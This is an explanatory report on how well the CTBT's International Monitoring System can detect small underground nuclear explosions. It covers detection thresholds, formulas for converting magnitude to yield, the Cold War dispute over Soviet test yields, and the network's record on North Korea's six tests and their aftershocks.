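|---|---|---|
| National Academy of Sciences, 2002 | Completed network | 3.5 to 3 or lower in Europe, Asia, North America and North Africa |
| National Research Council, 2012 | 38 stations, late 2007 | 3.8 or lower worldwide; 3.4 in Europe, Asia, North America and North Africa |
| Kværna and Ringdal, 2013 | Primary network | 3.7 or lower worldwide; as low as 3.0 in parts of Europe, Central Asia and North America |
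| Gaebler and Ceranna, 2016 | Completed network | About 4.0 on average, with 3.9 in the northern hemisphere and 4.2 in the southern |

The first three estimates are consistent. The National Research Council expected the missing stations to lower the 2007 figures by another 0.1 or 0.2 magnitude units in Asia, much of Africa and the Indian Ocean. It considered the network's capability quite similar to what the Academy had calculated in 2002, when the network was far from complete. This agreement is good evidence that the early forecast did not assume unrealistically quiet or reliable stations. It is weaker evidence for the threshold itself, because the later map was also a calculation.

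The German estimate differs from the worldwide figure of 3.7 by more than the table suggests, because 3.7 describes the least well-covered places and the German figure of 4.0 is an average. In the South Atlantic and Antarctica, the German threshold reached 4.6. Technical choices explain some of the gap. Gaebler and Ceranna measured noise at 0.8 to 2.2 hertz, although many stations detect weak signals more easily at 2 to 4 hertz, where there is less noise. Kværna and Ringdal subtracted 0.184 from all their values to make them comparable with older work. The type of source also matters, because the German figure is for an earthquake and would be about 0.2 lower for an explosion.

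A detection threshold quoted without its conditions is uncertain by several tenths of a magnitude unit, so the yield of the smallest explosion that the network can detect is uncertain by at least a factor of two. But all the estimates show the best coverage in the northern continents and the worst in the far south. Hydroacoustic stations make up for much of the weak seismic coverage in most of the southern oceans.

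The estimates also count only the primary stations, because auxiliary stations send data after the network has detected an event. Gaebler and Ceranna calculated that using all auxiliary stations for detection would lower the average threshold by about 0.1, and by more in some places. The National Research Council notes that the network is better at monitoring Novaya Zemlya than its map shows, because the map leaves out an auxiliary station on Spitsbergen.

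Detection and identification can have different thresholds. For teleseismic signals, the Academy used a rough rule that analysts need an event about half a magnitude unit larger to tell an explosion from an earthquake than to detect the event. With regional waves, the two thresholds may be nearly the same, because a clear recording from one nearby station can be enough for identification.

### How much the missing stations matter

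An incomplete network can perform almost as well as a complete one. In July 2001, 35 of the 49 primary stations with a fixed location were in place, though several of them sent no data. NORSAR compared the network at that time with the full one and found an average loss of only 0.06 magnitude units. The loss was small mainly because most of the sensitive arrays were already running. For stations that did not yet exist, NORSAR had to assume a noise level, usually that of a similar station elsewhere, and it named this as an important uncertainty.

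The German model gives similar results. Gaebler and Ceranna removed stations at random, running 100 trials for each number removed. The average threshold rose by less than 0.05 magnitude units with 44 of the 50 stations working, and by about 0.2 with half of them working. The 45 primary stations certified at the end of 2025 should therefore perform almost as well as the full network, as long as they are sending data.

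Losses in particular regions can be much larger than these averages. In 2001 the loss in south-west Asia was as high as 0.47 units, eight times the global average. Removing stations at random is also a poor model of cheating, because a state that wanted to cheat would switch off the stations closest to its own test site. Some stations are harder to replace than others. NORSAR found that a station in the Central African Republic was one of the most sensitive, but that station had sent no data since January 2003.

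### Checks against ordinary earthquakes

The most direct way to find a station's threshold is to check which earthquakes it detects and which it misses. NORSAR's *P-wave Detectability Study of Existing World-Wide Seismograph Stations* (1977) recommended this over theoretical estimates. This method requires a long period of observation and a reference catalogue of earthquakes and their magnitudes. The IDC's Reviewed Event Bulletin has provided such a catalogue for the IMS since 1999.

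In 2009 NORSAR used ten years of the bulletin to measure the detection thresholds of individual stations. For example, it measured the threshold of ARCES, an array in northern Norway, for earthquakes in a small area of China more than 6,000 kilometres away. For each earthquake that ARCES had recorded, the researchers calculated how much smaller it could have been and still been detected. The average threshold was magnitude 3.55.

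That figure was too optimistic because it averaged only the earthquakes that ARCES detected. The array missed a rapidly growing share of earthquakes as magnitude fell below 4, and those it did record had often arrived at a quiet moment or along a favourable path. When the researchers also counted the missed earthquakes, the threshold rose to 3.67. In *Application of Detection Probabilities in the IDC Global Phase Association Process*, Kværna, Ringdal and Given later repeated the analysis with a different version of the magnitude scale. The threshold was 3.69 for detected earthquakes alone and 3.81 with the missed ones included, so the bias was again 0.12 units.

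They also tried a simpler method that uses only whether each earthquake was detected. For each range of magnitudes, they calculated the share of earthquakes that ARCES detected, then fitted the curve Φ((m − μ)/σ) to these shares. Across 580 areas with enough data, the results were consistent with those of the more elaborate method. This supports both the threshold and the shape of the curve, and the network calculation depends on both.

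The same curves can expose mistakes in the IDC's automatic list of events. In one case the software had combined signals from four stations into an event in north-west Africa. If the event had been real, three of those stations would have had almost no chance of detecting it, while a sensitive array in Niger, which recorded nothing, would have had a 98 percent chance. Kværna and colleagues concluded that the event was false, as the IDC's analysts had already done.

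Gaebler and Ceranna compared their model with the bulletin at three stations, in Australia, Germany and Bolivia. The smallest events each station had detected generally matched the prediction out to 120 degrees, a third of the way around the globe. The comparison suggested that the true threshold might be somewhat lower than their estimate of 4.0.

The bulletin did not support Gaebler and Ceranna's most optimistic result. Waves that pass through the Earth's core converge at about 145 degrees from the event and can be unusually strong there. Including them in the model lowered the average threshold from 4.0 to 3.6, and to 3.3 in the southern hemisphere. The model predicted that stations at these distances would detect events as small as magnitude 2.1, but the bulletin contained none that small. One reason is that an event normally enters the bulletin only if closer stations have also recorded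 it. Gaebler and Ceranna warned that the improvement came from idealised simulations and might not reflect what the network can really do.

Testing a whole network is harder than testing one station. *Seismic Network Detection Threshold in Flinn-Engdahl Seismic Regions* (2013), a poster presented at a CTBTO conference, describes two ways to obtain a network's threshold for each seismic region. Researchers can infer it from the events in the bulletin or predict it with a program that uses the stations' properties.

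Earthquake statistics allow a rough version of the first approach. According to the National Research Council, about 21 events a day worldwide exceed magnitude 4.0 on the IDC's scale, and lowering the cutoff by one unit raises the count about tenfold. A network that recorded everything above magnitude 3.6 and nothing below it would therefore list slightly more than 50 events a day. The prototype data centre's bulletin averaged about 50, which suggests a threshold near 3.6. This estimate is approximate because a real bulletin includes some smaller events and misses some larger ones, but it is close to the calculated thresholds.

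The bulletin is an incomplete reference because it omits events that the whole network missed. This matters little when estimating a single station's threshold, because the other stations detect earthquakes that station misses. To estimate the network's own threshold, researchers need an independent catalogue, such as one from a dense local network. Evaluators of the 1995–96 trial used such catalogues.

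Where earthquakes are rare, as in most of Russia, researchers must use an average curve of amplitude against distance, and a station's true threshold is typically 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units above or below the one this curve predicts. Some stations do better than predicted. The NORES array in Norway, for example, was exceptionally good at detecting explosions at Semipalatinsk, thousands of kilometres away, but seismologists learned this only because the Soviet Union was testing there.

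## From seismic magnitude to explosive yield

A detection threshold of magnitude 3.5 does not correspond to a single number of kilotons. Two explosions of equal yield can produce P-waves of quite different strength, depending on their depth, the rock around them and the regions their waves cross. To convert magnitude into yield, seismologists fit a formula to past explosions of known yield:

mb = A + B log₁₀ Y

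Y is the yield in kilotons, A is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and B measures how fast magnitude grows with yield. A and B are reliable only for explosions similar to the ones used to estimate them.

### Two formulas for hard rock

In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences used two formulas for tamped explosions in hard rock. The first comes from studies of Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk:

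mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

The second is more suitable for small explosions fired at a fixed depth:

mb = 4.4 + log₁₀ Y

At magnitude 3.5, the first formula gives log₁₀ Y = (3.5 − 4.45)/0.75, or about −1.27, a yield of about 0.055 kilotons. The second gives log₁₀ Y = 3.5 − 4.4 = −0.9, or about 0.125 kilotons. The same signal could therefore come from a 55-ton or a 125-ton explosion. The Academy used rounded values between the two for its map of the network's capability.

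| Magnitude | Semipalatinsk formula | Fixed-depth formula | Value used for the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 55 tons | 125 tons | About 100 tons |
| 3.25 | 25 tons | 71 tons | About 60 tons |
| 3.00 | 12 tons | 40 tons | About 30 tons |
| 2.75 | 5 tons | 22 tons | About 20 tons |
| 2.50 | 3 tons | 13 tons | About 10 tons |

The two formulas give the same yield at about 1.6 kilotons and diverge below that. At magnitude 2.5, their yield estimates differ by a factor of more than four.

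The formulas diverge because they are based on different assumptions about depth. Weapons states usually buried larger devices deeper to keep the radioactive gas underground, and deeper explosions turn less of their energy into seismic waves. In the Semipalatinsk formula, ten times the yield therefore produces only 5.6 times the amplitude. If the depth stays the same, amplitude is proportional to yield, and B is 1.

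Using the Semipalatinsk formula for an explosion of a few tons means assuming that the tester would bury the device very close to the surface. The National Research Council thought this unlikely and set B to 1 for all explosions below magnitude 4. That choice gives a larger yield for the same magnitude, which lowers the network's estimated capability.

### Rock and region

The material around the device can matter even more than its depth. According to the National Academy of Sciences, producing a given magnitude may take a tenth of the hard-rock yield or less in water or clay, and ten times that yield or more in soft rock. A magnitude 3.5 signal could come from about 100 tons in hard rock, 10 tons in water or 1,000 tons in soft rock. *Progress in CTBT Monitoring Since its 1999 Senate Defeat* (Hafemeister, 2007) reports that the panel's worst case was deep, loose, dry sediment.

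Some differences in rock have a much smaller effect. Explosions of the same yield in hard rock, in salt and below the water table differ by only about 0.1 magnitude units once seismologists have corrected for the path of the waves.

The path correction depends on the region. P-waves lose strength when they cross unusually hot rock in the upper mantle, the layer beneath the Earth's crust. The mantle is hot under the American test site in Nevada and cool under Semipalatinsk. The National Research Council puts A at 4.05 in Nevada, 4.30 at Novaya Zemlya and 4.45 in eastern Kazakhstan, with B at 0.75 in each case. An explosion in Nevada therefore has three to four times the yield of one in eastern Kazakhstan with the same magnitude.

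The hot rock beneath the test site weakens the waves on their way to every distant station, so adding more of these stations does not remove this error. Averaging many recordings gives a more precise magnitude, but analysts who use the wrong value of A will still get the wrong yield.

### The dispute over Soviet yields

The United States made this mistake with Soviet tests for years. In July 1974 the two countries signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Stations around the world could easily detect and identify an explosion of that size. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the dispute was over whether seismologists could measure its yield accurately enough.

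American analysts used a formula based on tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, two regions with a hot upper mantle. Without a correction, the formula would overestimate the yield of any explosion at the Soviet sites. With the constants published in 2012, a 150-kiloton test in eastern Kazakhstan should have a magnitude of about 6.1, which the Nevada formula converts into about 510 kilotons.

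The United States had known about the problem since the mid-1960s. In 1965 it set off an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island, outside the hot region. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

The United States and the Soviet Union began observing the 150-kiloton limit in April 1976, before either had ratified the treaty. The US Air Force Technical Applications Center soon reported Soviet yields well above the limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge.

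In 1977 the Center's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a "bias correction" for the difference between the test sites. But the panel recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data indicated, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. This made it more likely that legal tests would look like violations. With the constants published in 2012, applying half the correction would still give an estimate of about 280 kilotons for a 150-kiloton Soviet test. The formula the government used was classified, so this calculation is only an illustration.

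Some critics of the treaty thought even this correction was too generous. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, presents it as a way for the Carter administration to avoid confronting Moscow, since it brought tests that had looked like 300 kilotons within the limit. According to the Foundation, Soviet tests again appeared to exceed the limit by about a factor of two within a year. A correction half as large as needed would produce an error of about this size even if the Soviet Union were testing at exactly 150 kilotons.

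From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, while the evidence for a larger correction grew. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, reviewed that evidence in 1988. Seismologists could check the correction using surface waves, which largely bypass the hot mantle. For explosions with equally strong surface waves, P-wave magnitudes were 0.3 to 0.4 units lower in Nevada than at the Soviet sites. Heat-flow measurements and the loss of high frequencies from waves passing under Nevada also indicated hot rock. The government increased the correction several times in response to such findings.

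### Random and systematic error

The two sides in Washington also disagreed about what the remaining uncertainty meant. Officials described the seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of estimates for a test of exactly 150 kilotons would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300.

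Van der Vink and Paine object that this made cheating sound much easier than it was. A 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of appearing to be 150 kilotons or smaller, and about the same chance of appearing larger than 600 kilotons. A state that planned to exceed the limit could not know in advance whether its test would appear smaller or larger than it was.

Their argument is sound for random errors, which vary from one test to the next. A systematic error is the same every time, and OTA notes that a state could exploit a large one if the other side failed to recognise it. But the bias in the American formula made Soviet tests look larger than they were, so it could not have helped the Soviet Union cheat.

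The two kinds of error also need different remedies. Combining independent measurements reduces random error. If each of several methods has an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor for Z methods is:

F = e^(ln K/√Z)

Combining three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two gives yield estimates accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. In Nevada, estimates from P-waves alone were accurate to within a factor of 1.45, and adding two other seismic measurements reduced this to 1.33. OTA expected the combined method to achieve only a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 at the Soviet site, because the systematic error would remain. To remove that error, seismologists had to calibrate the site by recording explosions there with independently known yields.

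After ratification, the treaty required each side to give the other the yields of two past tests in each geologically distinct testing area. But the US Senate put off ratification, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately. So it was June 1988 before the two governments exchanged the data that could have answered these doubts.

### The joint measurements of 1988

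In August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites to measure one nuclear explosion in each country. The American technique, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the device. The shock wave crushed and shortened the cable, and the rate of shortening indicated the yield. Because CORRTEX measured the explosion at close range, the hot mantle under Nevada could not affect the result.

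Each explosion was supposed to have a yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. If they did, their seismic magnitudes confirmed the difference between the test sites that seismologists had already estimated from a distance. The National Academy of Sciences credits cooperation under the treaty with giving both countries a shared understanding of how magnitude relates to yield at their sites.

CORRTEX was also subject to error. According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, it measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the United States over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had given 140 kilotons, the planned yield. American officials said the test was clearly within the limit.

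Another check became possible in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. For four of them, a station in Norway had recorded a type of wave that travels through the Earth's crust. The yields estimated from these recordings were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published yields, which is the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX.

In February 1990 the US government stopped calling the Soviet tests "likely" violations and wrote instead that "past evidence suggested" some had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990, according to the Arms Control Association. Even with the best correction, a few Soviet tests appear to exceed 150 kilotons, but no more than random error would produce if all of them were within the limit.

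Van der Vink and Paine also argue that opponents of a complete test ban deliberately exaggerated the uncertainty. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had supported a project to place seismic stations near the Soviet test site, so he was not neutral. Their claim about motives is harder to check than their technical argument, which OTA's findings support.

### How small an explosion the network can detect

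Published yield figures for the IMS differ by more than a factor of ten, even though all are for explosions the tester does not try to muffle.

| Estimate | Magnitude | Yield | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal aim of the 1990s | About 4 | About 1,000 tons | Worldwide |
| National Academy of Sciences, 2002 | 3.0 to 3.25 | 30 to 60 tons | Hard rock in most of Europe, Asia and North Africa |
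| National Research Council, 2012 | 3.8 | 220 tons, or 560 where waves travel poorly | Hard rock, worldwide |
| National Research Council, 2012 | 3.4 | 90 tons, or 220 where waves travel poorly | Hard rock in Europe, Asia and North Africa |
| Floyd for the CTBTO, 2026 | Not given | About 500 tons | No region or rock type given |

The one-kiloton aim dates from a time when most monitoring experience was with teleseismic waves. Even then, some experts thought the network would do better. In *Summing Up*, a guide to the treaty from the late 1990s, Hafemeister called magnitude 4, or about one kiloton, "too cautious". He expected regional stations to lower the threshold to about magnitude 3, which he converted into "mere tenths of a kiloton". A few years later, the Academy converted the same magnitude into about 30 tons, a yield at least three times smaller.

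The Academy's figure of 30 to 60 tons was for detection by the completed network. Its main conclusion was more cautious: the network could detect explosions and identify them as such down to 100 tons in hard rock in Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. For other kinds of rock, it allowed for a yield up to ten times larger or smaller.

The Research Council's 2012 figures are higher mainly because they describe the network in late 2007, when it was incomplete. The improvement the Council expected from the missing stations would lower its 90-ton figure to between 56 and 71 tons in Asia, close to the upper end of the Academy's range.

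For regions such as Iran and much of Turkey, where waves travel poorly, the Research Council used Nevada's value of A. This is a cautious way to set a threshold because it assumes that a weak signal could come from a larger explosion. In the dispute over Soviet tests, the same assumption had made legal explosions look like violations.

The CTBTO says the network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more (Floyd 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). The statement does not explain how the CTBTO arrived at this figure. The figure is close to the 560 tons that the Research Council calculated for places where waves travel poorly and the network is least sensitive, so it may be meant to hold almost everywhere.

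Floyd may also have been referring to identifying explosions as well as detecting them. In a second statement eleven days later, Floyd (2026) gave a figure of about 500 tons for "identifying events consistent with nuclear test explosions", which can require a stronger signal than detection alone. Floyd also reported in that statement that the network had detected two very small seismic events in western China on 22 June 2020, both far below the 500-ton level. The network can therefore detect events smaller than 500 tons, at least in that region.

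The CTBTO has not always mentioned a lower limit. In October 2025, Floyd (2025) claimed that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". None of the published estimates supports this claim. In 2026 he told reporters at the United Nations that the CTBTO was "way less confident" below 500 tons, according to Rudaw.

The 500-ton figure is cautious for hard rock in most of Europe, Asia and North Africa, at 8 to 17 times the Academy's estimate. The one-kiloton aim was even more cautious. But a state planning a secret test could look for a site with loose, dry sediment. The Academy's tenfold allowance for such material would raise its estimate to between 300 and 600 tons, leaving the 500-ton figure with little or no margin.

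A Soviet test in July 1985 offers some direct support for the lower figures. OTA reported that the NORES array in Norway recorded the 0.25-kiloton explosion from 3,800 kilometres away, with a signal about 30 times as strong as the noise. The detection threshold for the Academy's map was a ratio of only 3.2. If amplitude is proportional to yield, the array could have detected an explosion of about 27 tons at the same site at that threshold. But NORES was exceptionally sensitive to explosions at Semipalatinsk, so its result does not show what a whole network could detect. The 0.25-kiloton yield was also probably a seismic estimate, which would itself depend on the same kind of conversion from magnitude to yield.

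## The six North Korean tests compared with the earlier estimates

North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, all at its Punggye-ri site, and the IMS detected all six. The smallest had a magnitude of about 4.1. The 2002 map showed a threshold of 3.5 or lower in this part of Asia, which correctly implied that the IMS would detect every test. But a network with a threshold of 3.0 or 4.0 would very probably have detected all six too. Small aftershocks at the test site, some of which the network missed, are better evidence of where the threshold lies.

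### What the network recorded

*Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (Kitov, Bobrov and Rozhkov, 2021) lists the IDC's magnitudes and location areas for all six tests. The CTBTO published the station counts and reporting times below after each test. The yields are converted from the IDC magnitudes using two formulas that NORSAR applied to the first test: the Semipalatinsk formula and a version for Novaya Zemlya that uses 4.25 instead of 4.45.

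| Test | IDC magnitude | Seismic stations at first | Seismic stations in later analysis | Time to first report | Final location area | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.08 | More than 10 | 22 | Under 2 hours | 880 km² | 0.3–0.6 kt |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.51 | 23 | 61 | 90 minutes | 265 km² | 1.2–2.2 kt |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.92 | 25 | 94 | Just over 1 hour | 180 km² | 4–8 kt |
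| 6 January 2016 | 4.81 | 27 | 77 | About 1 hour | 193 km² | 3–6 kt |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.09 | 25 | More than 100 | Soon afterwards | 153 km² | 7–13 kt |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.07 | 36 | 131 | About 1 hour | 109 km² | 145–270 kt |

More stations recorded the later tests, partly because the explosions were larger and partly because the network had grown. CTBTO's *2009 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2009) reports that the IMS had 89 seismic stations at the time of the first test and 130 by the second. It had 160 by the third, according to CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013). In 2009 and 2013, member states received the first automatic results before North Korea announced the tests.

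The estimated location areas also shrank. In 2006 the first automatic estimate covered nearly 2,500 square kilometres, more than the 1,000 that an on-site inspection may cover, and analysts had to refine it. In 2009 the first estimate covered 860 square kilometres. After the test of January 2016, the IDC's analysts located the explosion to within about 9 kilometres, according to CTBTO's *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016).

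These areas allow for errors of several kilometres, and at least one such error occurred. The IDC's bulletin placed the 2009 explosion about 2.5 kilometres east of the 2006 one. *Waveform cross correlation for seismic monitoring of underground nuclear explosions* (Bobrov, Kitov and Rozhkov, 2013) reports that a more precise comparison of the recordings put it about 2 kilometres to the west. Satellite images and recordings from nearby stations supported the western position. A circle of 265 square kilometres has a radius of about 9 kilometres, so an inspection team would probably still have searched the right area.

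The IDC also had to correct its first magnitude estimates. In September 2016 it raised its estimate from 5.0 to 5.1, according to CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016). A year later it made a larger correction, from 5.8 to 6.1. NORSAR's *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017) gives a yield of 120 kilotons based on a magnitude of 5.8. The Novaya Zemlya formula gives almost the same yield for that magnitude, but nearly 300 kilotons for 6.1.

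The table agrees with published estimates for the 2006 and 2013 tests. *North Korea's first nuclear test*, from Johnston's Archive, gives a range of 0.2 to 1 kiloton for 2006 and describes the uncertainty as likely to remain without open information from North Korea. Blake's *Irish Seismometers Record North Korea Nuclear Test* gives the South Korean defence ministry's preliminary estimate for 2013 as 6 to 7 kilotons.

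### The test of October 2006

North Korea announced on 3 October 2006 that it intended to test a nuclear weapon, according to CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. This gave governments six days' warning, but the first detection did not depend on it. The IDC's computers compile a preliminary list of events around the clock from signals recorded by at least two primary stations. The list typically contains well over 100 events a day, some of them false (Pearce 2007, *North Korea*). On 9 October, it included an event in North Korea.

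The warning and the political interest led analysts at the IDC, which was still running in test mode, to speed up their work. They issued the Reviewed Event Bulletin on 11 October, as quickly as the treaty will require once it is in force. The bulletin listed more than 100 events for 9 October. Automatic screening did not dismiss the North Korean event as natural or non-nuclear, but it also left nine others unresolved. If North Korea had said nothing, governments would have found it harder to identify the nuclear test among the ten.

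The explosion was about 0.6 magnitude units above the highest threshold on the 2002 map for this region, so its signal had about four times the amplitude needed, or about twelve times using the map's lower values, near magnitude 3. The network also detected the explosion without many of the stations that the map assumed. According to Pearce, fewer than 60 percent of IMS stations were contributing data.

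The most useful station, an array at Wonju in South Korea about 440 kilometres from the test site, recorded the explosion, but its data were not reaching the IDC's operations. NORSAR's *The Capability for Seismic Monitoring of the North Korean Test Site* (2007) gives the array's signal-to-noise ratio as 195, compared with a highest ratio of 47 among the stations the IDC used, recorded in Australia. The other nearby array, at Ussuriysk in Russia, did not start operating until December 2008.

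Some stations were missing that morning, so estimates made for that day are a better guide than the 2002 map to what the network could detect. The IDC's hourly map gave a three-station threshold of about magnitude 3.5. NORSAR calculated a higher threshold, about 3.75 at the time of the test and close to 4.0 for most of the day. It used only seven of the stations operating then and required a signal four times as strong as the noise. The explosion was above even this cautious threshold, but for most of the day the margin would have been only about 0.1 magnitude units.

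The strength of the recorded signals makes it possible to check these figures. To be detected at three stations, an explosion has to be large enough for the third-best station. In the IDC's routine processing, which gave lower signal-to-noise ratios than NORSAR's analysis, the three highest were 25.4 in Finland, 15.0 in Japan and 14.5 in Nevada. If the signal in Nevada had been 3.6 times weaker, its ratio would have been 4, NORSAR's minimum. A factor of 3.6 is about 0.56 magnitude units:

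4.08 − log₁₀(14.5/4) ≈ 3.5

An explosion of about magnitude 3.5 would therefore have just reached NORSAR's minimum at three stations, which agrees with the IDC's hourly map. This estimate is more informative than detection alone because it uses the margin by which the stations recorded the explosion. But it rests on one explosion at one moment, and a smaller one might not have produced the same signal at reduced strength.

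The magnitude may be too high. Kværna raised this possibility in 2019 after comparing recordings of the North Korean tests at a single array in Norway. If the true magnitude was 0.2 units lower, the threshold in this calculation would also be 0.2 units lower.

### What the 2006 test could rule out

We can use the earlier example of ten identical stations to show how much can be learned from the 2006 result. The table gives the chance that such a network would have detected the North Korean tests with a higher or lower threshold.

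| Assumed 90 percent threshold | Chance of detecting the 2006 test | Chance of detecting all six tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | More than 99.9 percent | More than 99.9 percent |
| 3.5 | More than 99.9 percent | More than 99.9 percent |
| 4.0 | 97 percent | 97 percent |
| 4.25 | 53 percent | 53 percent |
| 4.5 | 6 percent | 5 percent |

The record of the six tests is hard to reconcile with a threshold of magnitude 4.5 around North Korea, the upper end of the range that Harjes calculated in 1984 for the northern part of the globe using teleseismic signals alone. But the tests are consistent with a threshold of either 3.0 or 4.0, although the corresponding yields differ by a factor of ten for small explosions at a fixed depth.

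The second and third columns are almost the same because the five later tests add very little. The 2009 explosion was about one magnitude unit above the IDC's estimated threshold for the morning of the first test, and the 2017 explosion was about 2.6 units above it. Detecting the later tests was an impressive demonstration that the organisation worked, but every serious estimate had predicted that they would be detected.

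The tests support the Academy's main 2002 forecast, that the completed network would detect any unconcealed explosion of at least one kiloton. The network was still incomplete when it detected a North Korean test that was probably smaller than one kiloton. This supports the forecast only for North Korea, where old rock carries seismic waves efficiently. The National Research Council lists North Korea, most of Russia and large parts of China among the regions where these waves travel better.

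All six North Korean tests were well above the Academy's lower limits of 10 to 100 tons. The smallest produced a signal about four times as strong as that of a 100-ton explosion in hard rock.

### NORSAR's estimate for the test site

NORSAR published its estimate in February 2007, more than two years before the second test. It used threshold monitoring, calibrated with the 2006 explosion, to set an upper limit on the magnitude of any event at the site that could go unnoticed. Each station had recorded that magnitude 4.1 explosion, so NORSAR could calculate how strongly a smaller one at the same site would shake the ground at the station.

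| Stations used | Upper limit on an unnoticed event | Three-station detection threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Those operating on 9 October 2006, without Wonju | About 3.0 | About 4.0, or 3.75 at the time of the test |
| With Wonju | 2.3 to 2.5 | About 3.8 |
| With Wonju and Mudanjiang | 2.1 to 2.3 | About 3.5 |

Mudanjiang, a station in north-eastern China 370 kilometres from the test site, is not part of the IMS, but its data are openly available. Adding it and Wonju lowered the upper limit by almost a full magnitude unit but the detection threshold by only about half a unit, because detection still depends on the third-best station.

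An analyst might not notice an event at the upper limit, so NORSAR suggested adding about half a magnitude unit to get a practical detection threshold. For the IMS with Wonju, that gives magnitude 2.8 to 3.0. The Research Council's formula for small explosions in such regions, mb = 4.45 + log₁₀ Y, converts this to a yield of 22 to 35 tons.

NORSAR was more optimistic. It equated magnitude 2.0 with about one ton and judged that the available stations, including Mudanjiang, would be unlikely to miss a tamped explosion of several tons. But the one-ton figure comes from extending formulas with a slope of 0.75 far below the yields used to derive them. With the Research Council's slope of 1, magnitude 2.0 corresponds to 3.5 tons, and the extra half unit of magnitude raises this to 11 tons. NORSAR acknowledged the uncertainty of extrapolating so far and warned that it did not know whether a tester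 could muffle an explosion at the site.

The estimate also relied on a single calibration explosion. To allow for this, NORSAR assumed that magnitudes at different stations would scatter by 0.3 units, instead of the 0.2 it considered realistic for a small, well-known area. Later explosions at the site gave seismologists more recordings for calibration, but those explosions were all too large to test whether NORSAR's limits were right.

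### How waveform matching lowers the threshold

Standard detection software looks for a sudden increase in ground motion. Seismologists can also use waveform matching, in which they take the recording of a past explosion as a template and search new data for weaker copies of it. This works because two explosions close together send their waves through nearly the same rock, so their recordings at any one station look very similar.

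At each moment, the computer compares the template with a stretch of new data of equal length and calculates a correlation coefficient:

CC = Σxₖyₖ / √(Σxₖ² · Σyₖ²)

Here xₖ are the values of the new recording and yₖ those of the template. Two recordings with the same shape give a coefficient of 1, even if one is a thousand times weaker. Unrelated noise gives a coefficient near 0. At an array, the computer averages the coefficients from all the sensors, which suppresses chance similarities. The recordings of the North Korean explosions match closely, with coefficients above 0.9, so Kitov and colleagues can use them to locate the tests relative to each other to within 100 metres. All the tests from 2009 onwards took place within a circle about two kilometres across, according to *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021).

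Bobrov and colleagues at the CTBTO used the method to recover valid signals only 0.7 times as strong as the surrounding noise. Where good templates were available, matching lowered the detection threshold by 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units compared with the IDC's standard software. This roughly doubles the number of events found, because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones.

At the North Korean site, the gain may be greater. Bobrov and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Steven Gibbons and Frode Ringdal, which used the 2006 explosion as a template for the Matsushiro array in Japan and put the threshold at magnitude 3.0 with a negligible rate of false alarms. Bobrov and colleagues used more stations and estimated a threshold of 2.5 to 3.0. These results agree well with NORSAR's practical threshold but are not fully independent of it, because both methods used the 2006 explosion for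 calibration.

The greatest limitation is the need for a template. In 2006 the site had no earlier explosion to serve as one, so only standard processing could detect the first test. Monitors would lose the advantage again if a state moved its next test to a new region. Bobrov and colleagues tried to fill such gaps by shifting good templates to places several hundred kilometres from the original event. For earthquakes off Sumatra, the shifted templates worked about as well as real local ones. They also planned to try artificial templates for areas without earthquakes.

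### Aftershocks near the threshold

The tests of September 2016 and September 2017 set off small earthquakes at the test site, and by 2021 seismologists had found almost ninety. These aftershocks are small enough to test the detection threshold, and most fall in the range where, according to the estimates, the network would start missing events.

*Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (Kitov and Rozhkov, 2017) examines the first six aftershocks of the North Korean tests. The IDC's standard automatic processing found only the two largest, of magnitude 4.1 and 3.4. Waveform matching found the other four. The network detected the largest even though it was about two magnitude units smaller than the 2017 explosion and occurred only 8.5 minutes later, while the ground was still disturbed. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) attributes this aftershock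 to the probable collapse of the cavity that the explosion had created.

Kitov and colleagues list a larger group of 25 aftershocks that the IDC's analysts confirmed between September 2016 and July 2021. They calculate each one's relative magnitude by comparing its signal with those of known events at the site. Three or more stations recorded 14 of the 18 aftershocks at 3.0 or above well enough to use, but only two of the seven smaller ones. This suggests that the three-station threshold for this site was somewhat above magnitude 3, slightly lower than the 3.5 on the IDC's map for October 2006. Both nearby arrays were working by the time of the aftershocks.

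The list overstates how well the network routinely detects events. Matching had already flagged some of the events for the analysts, some of the stations counted were not primary stations, and the list leaves out every aftershock that the analysts did not confirm. On the other hand, the network might detect explosions more easily than earthquakes, because an explosion produces stronger P-waves than an earthquake with the same seismic energy.

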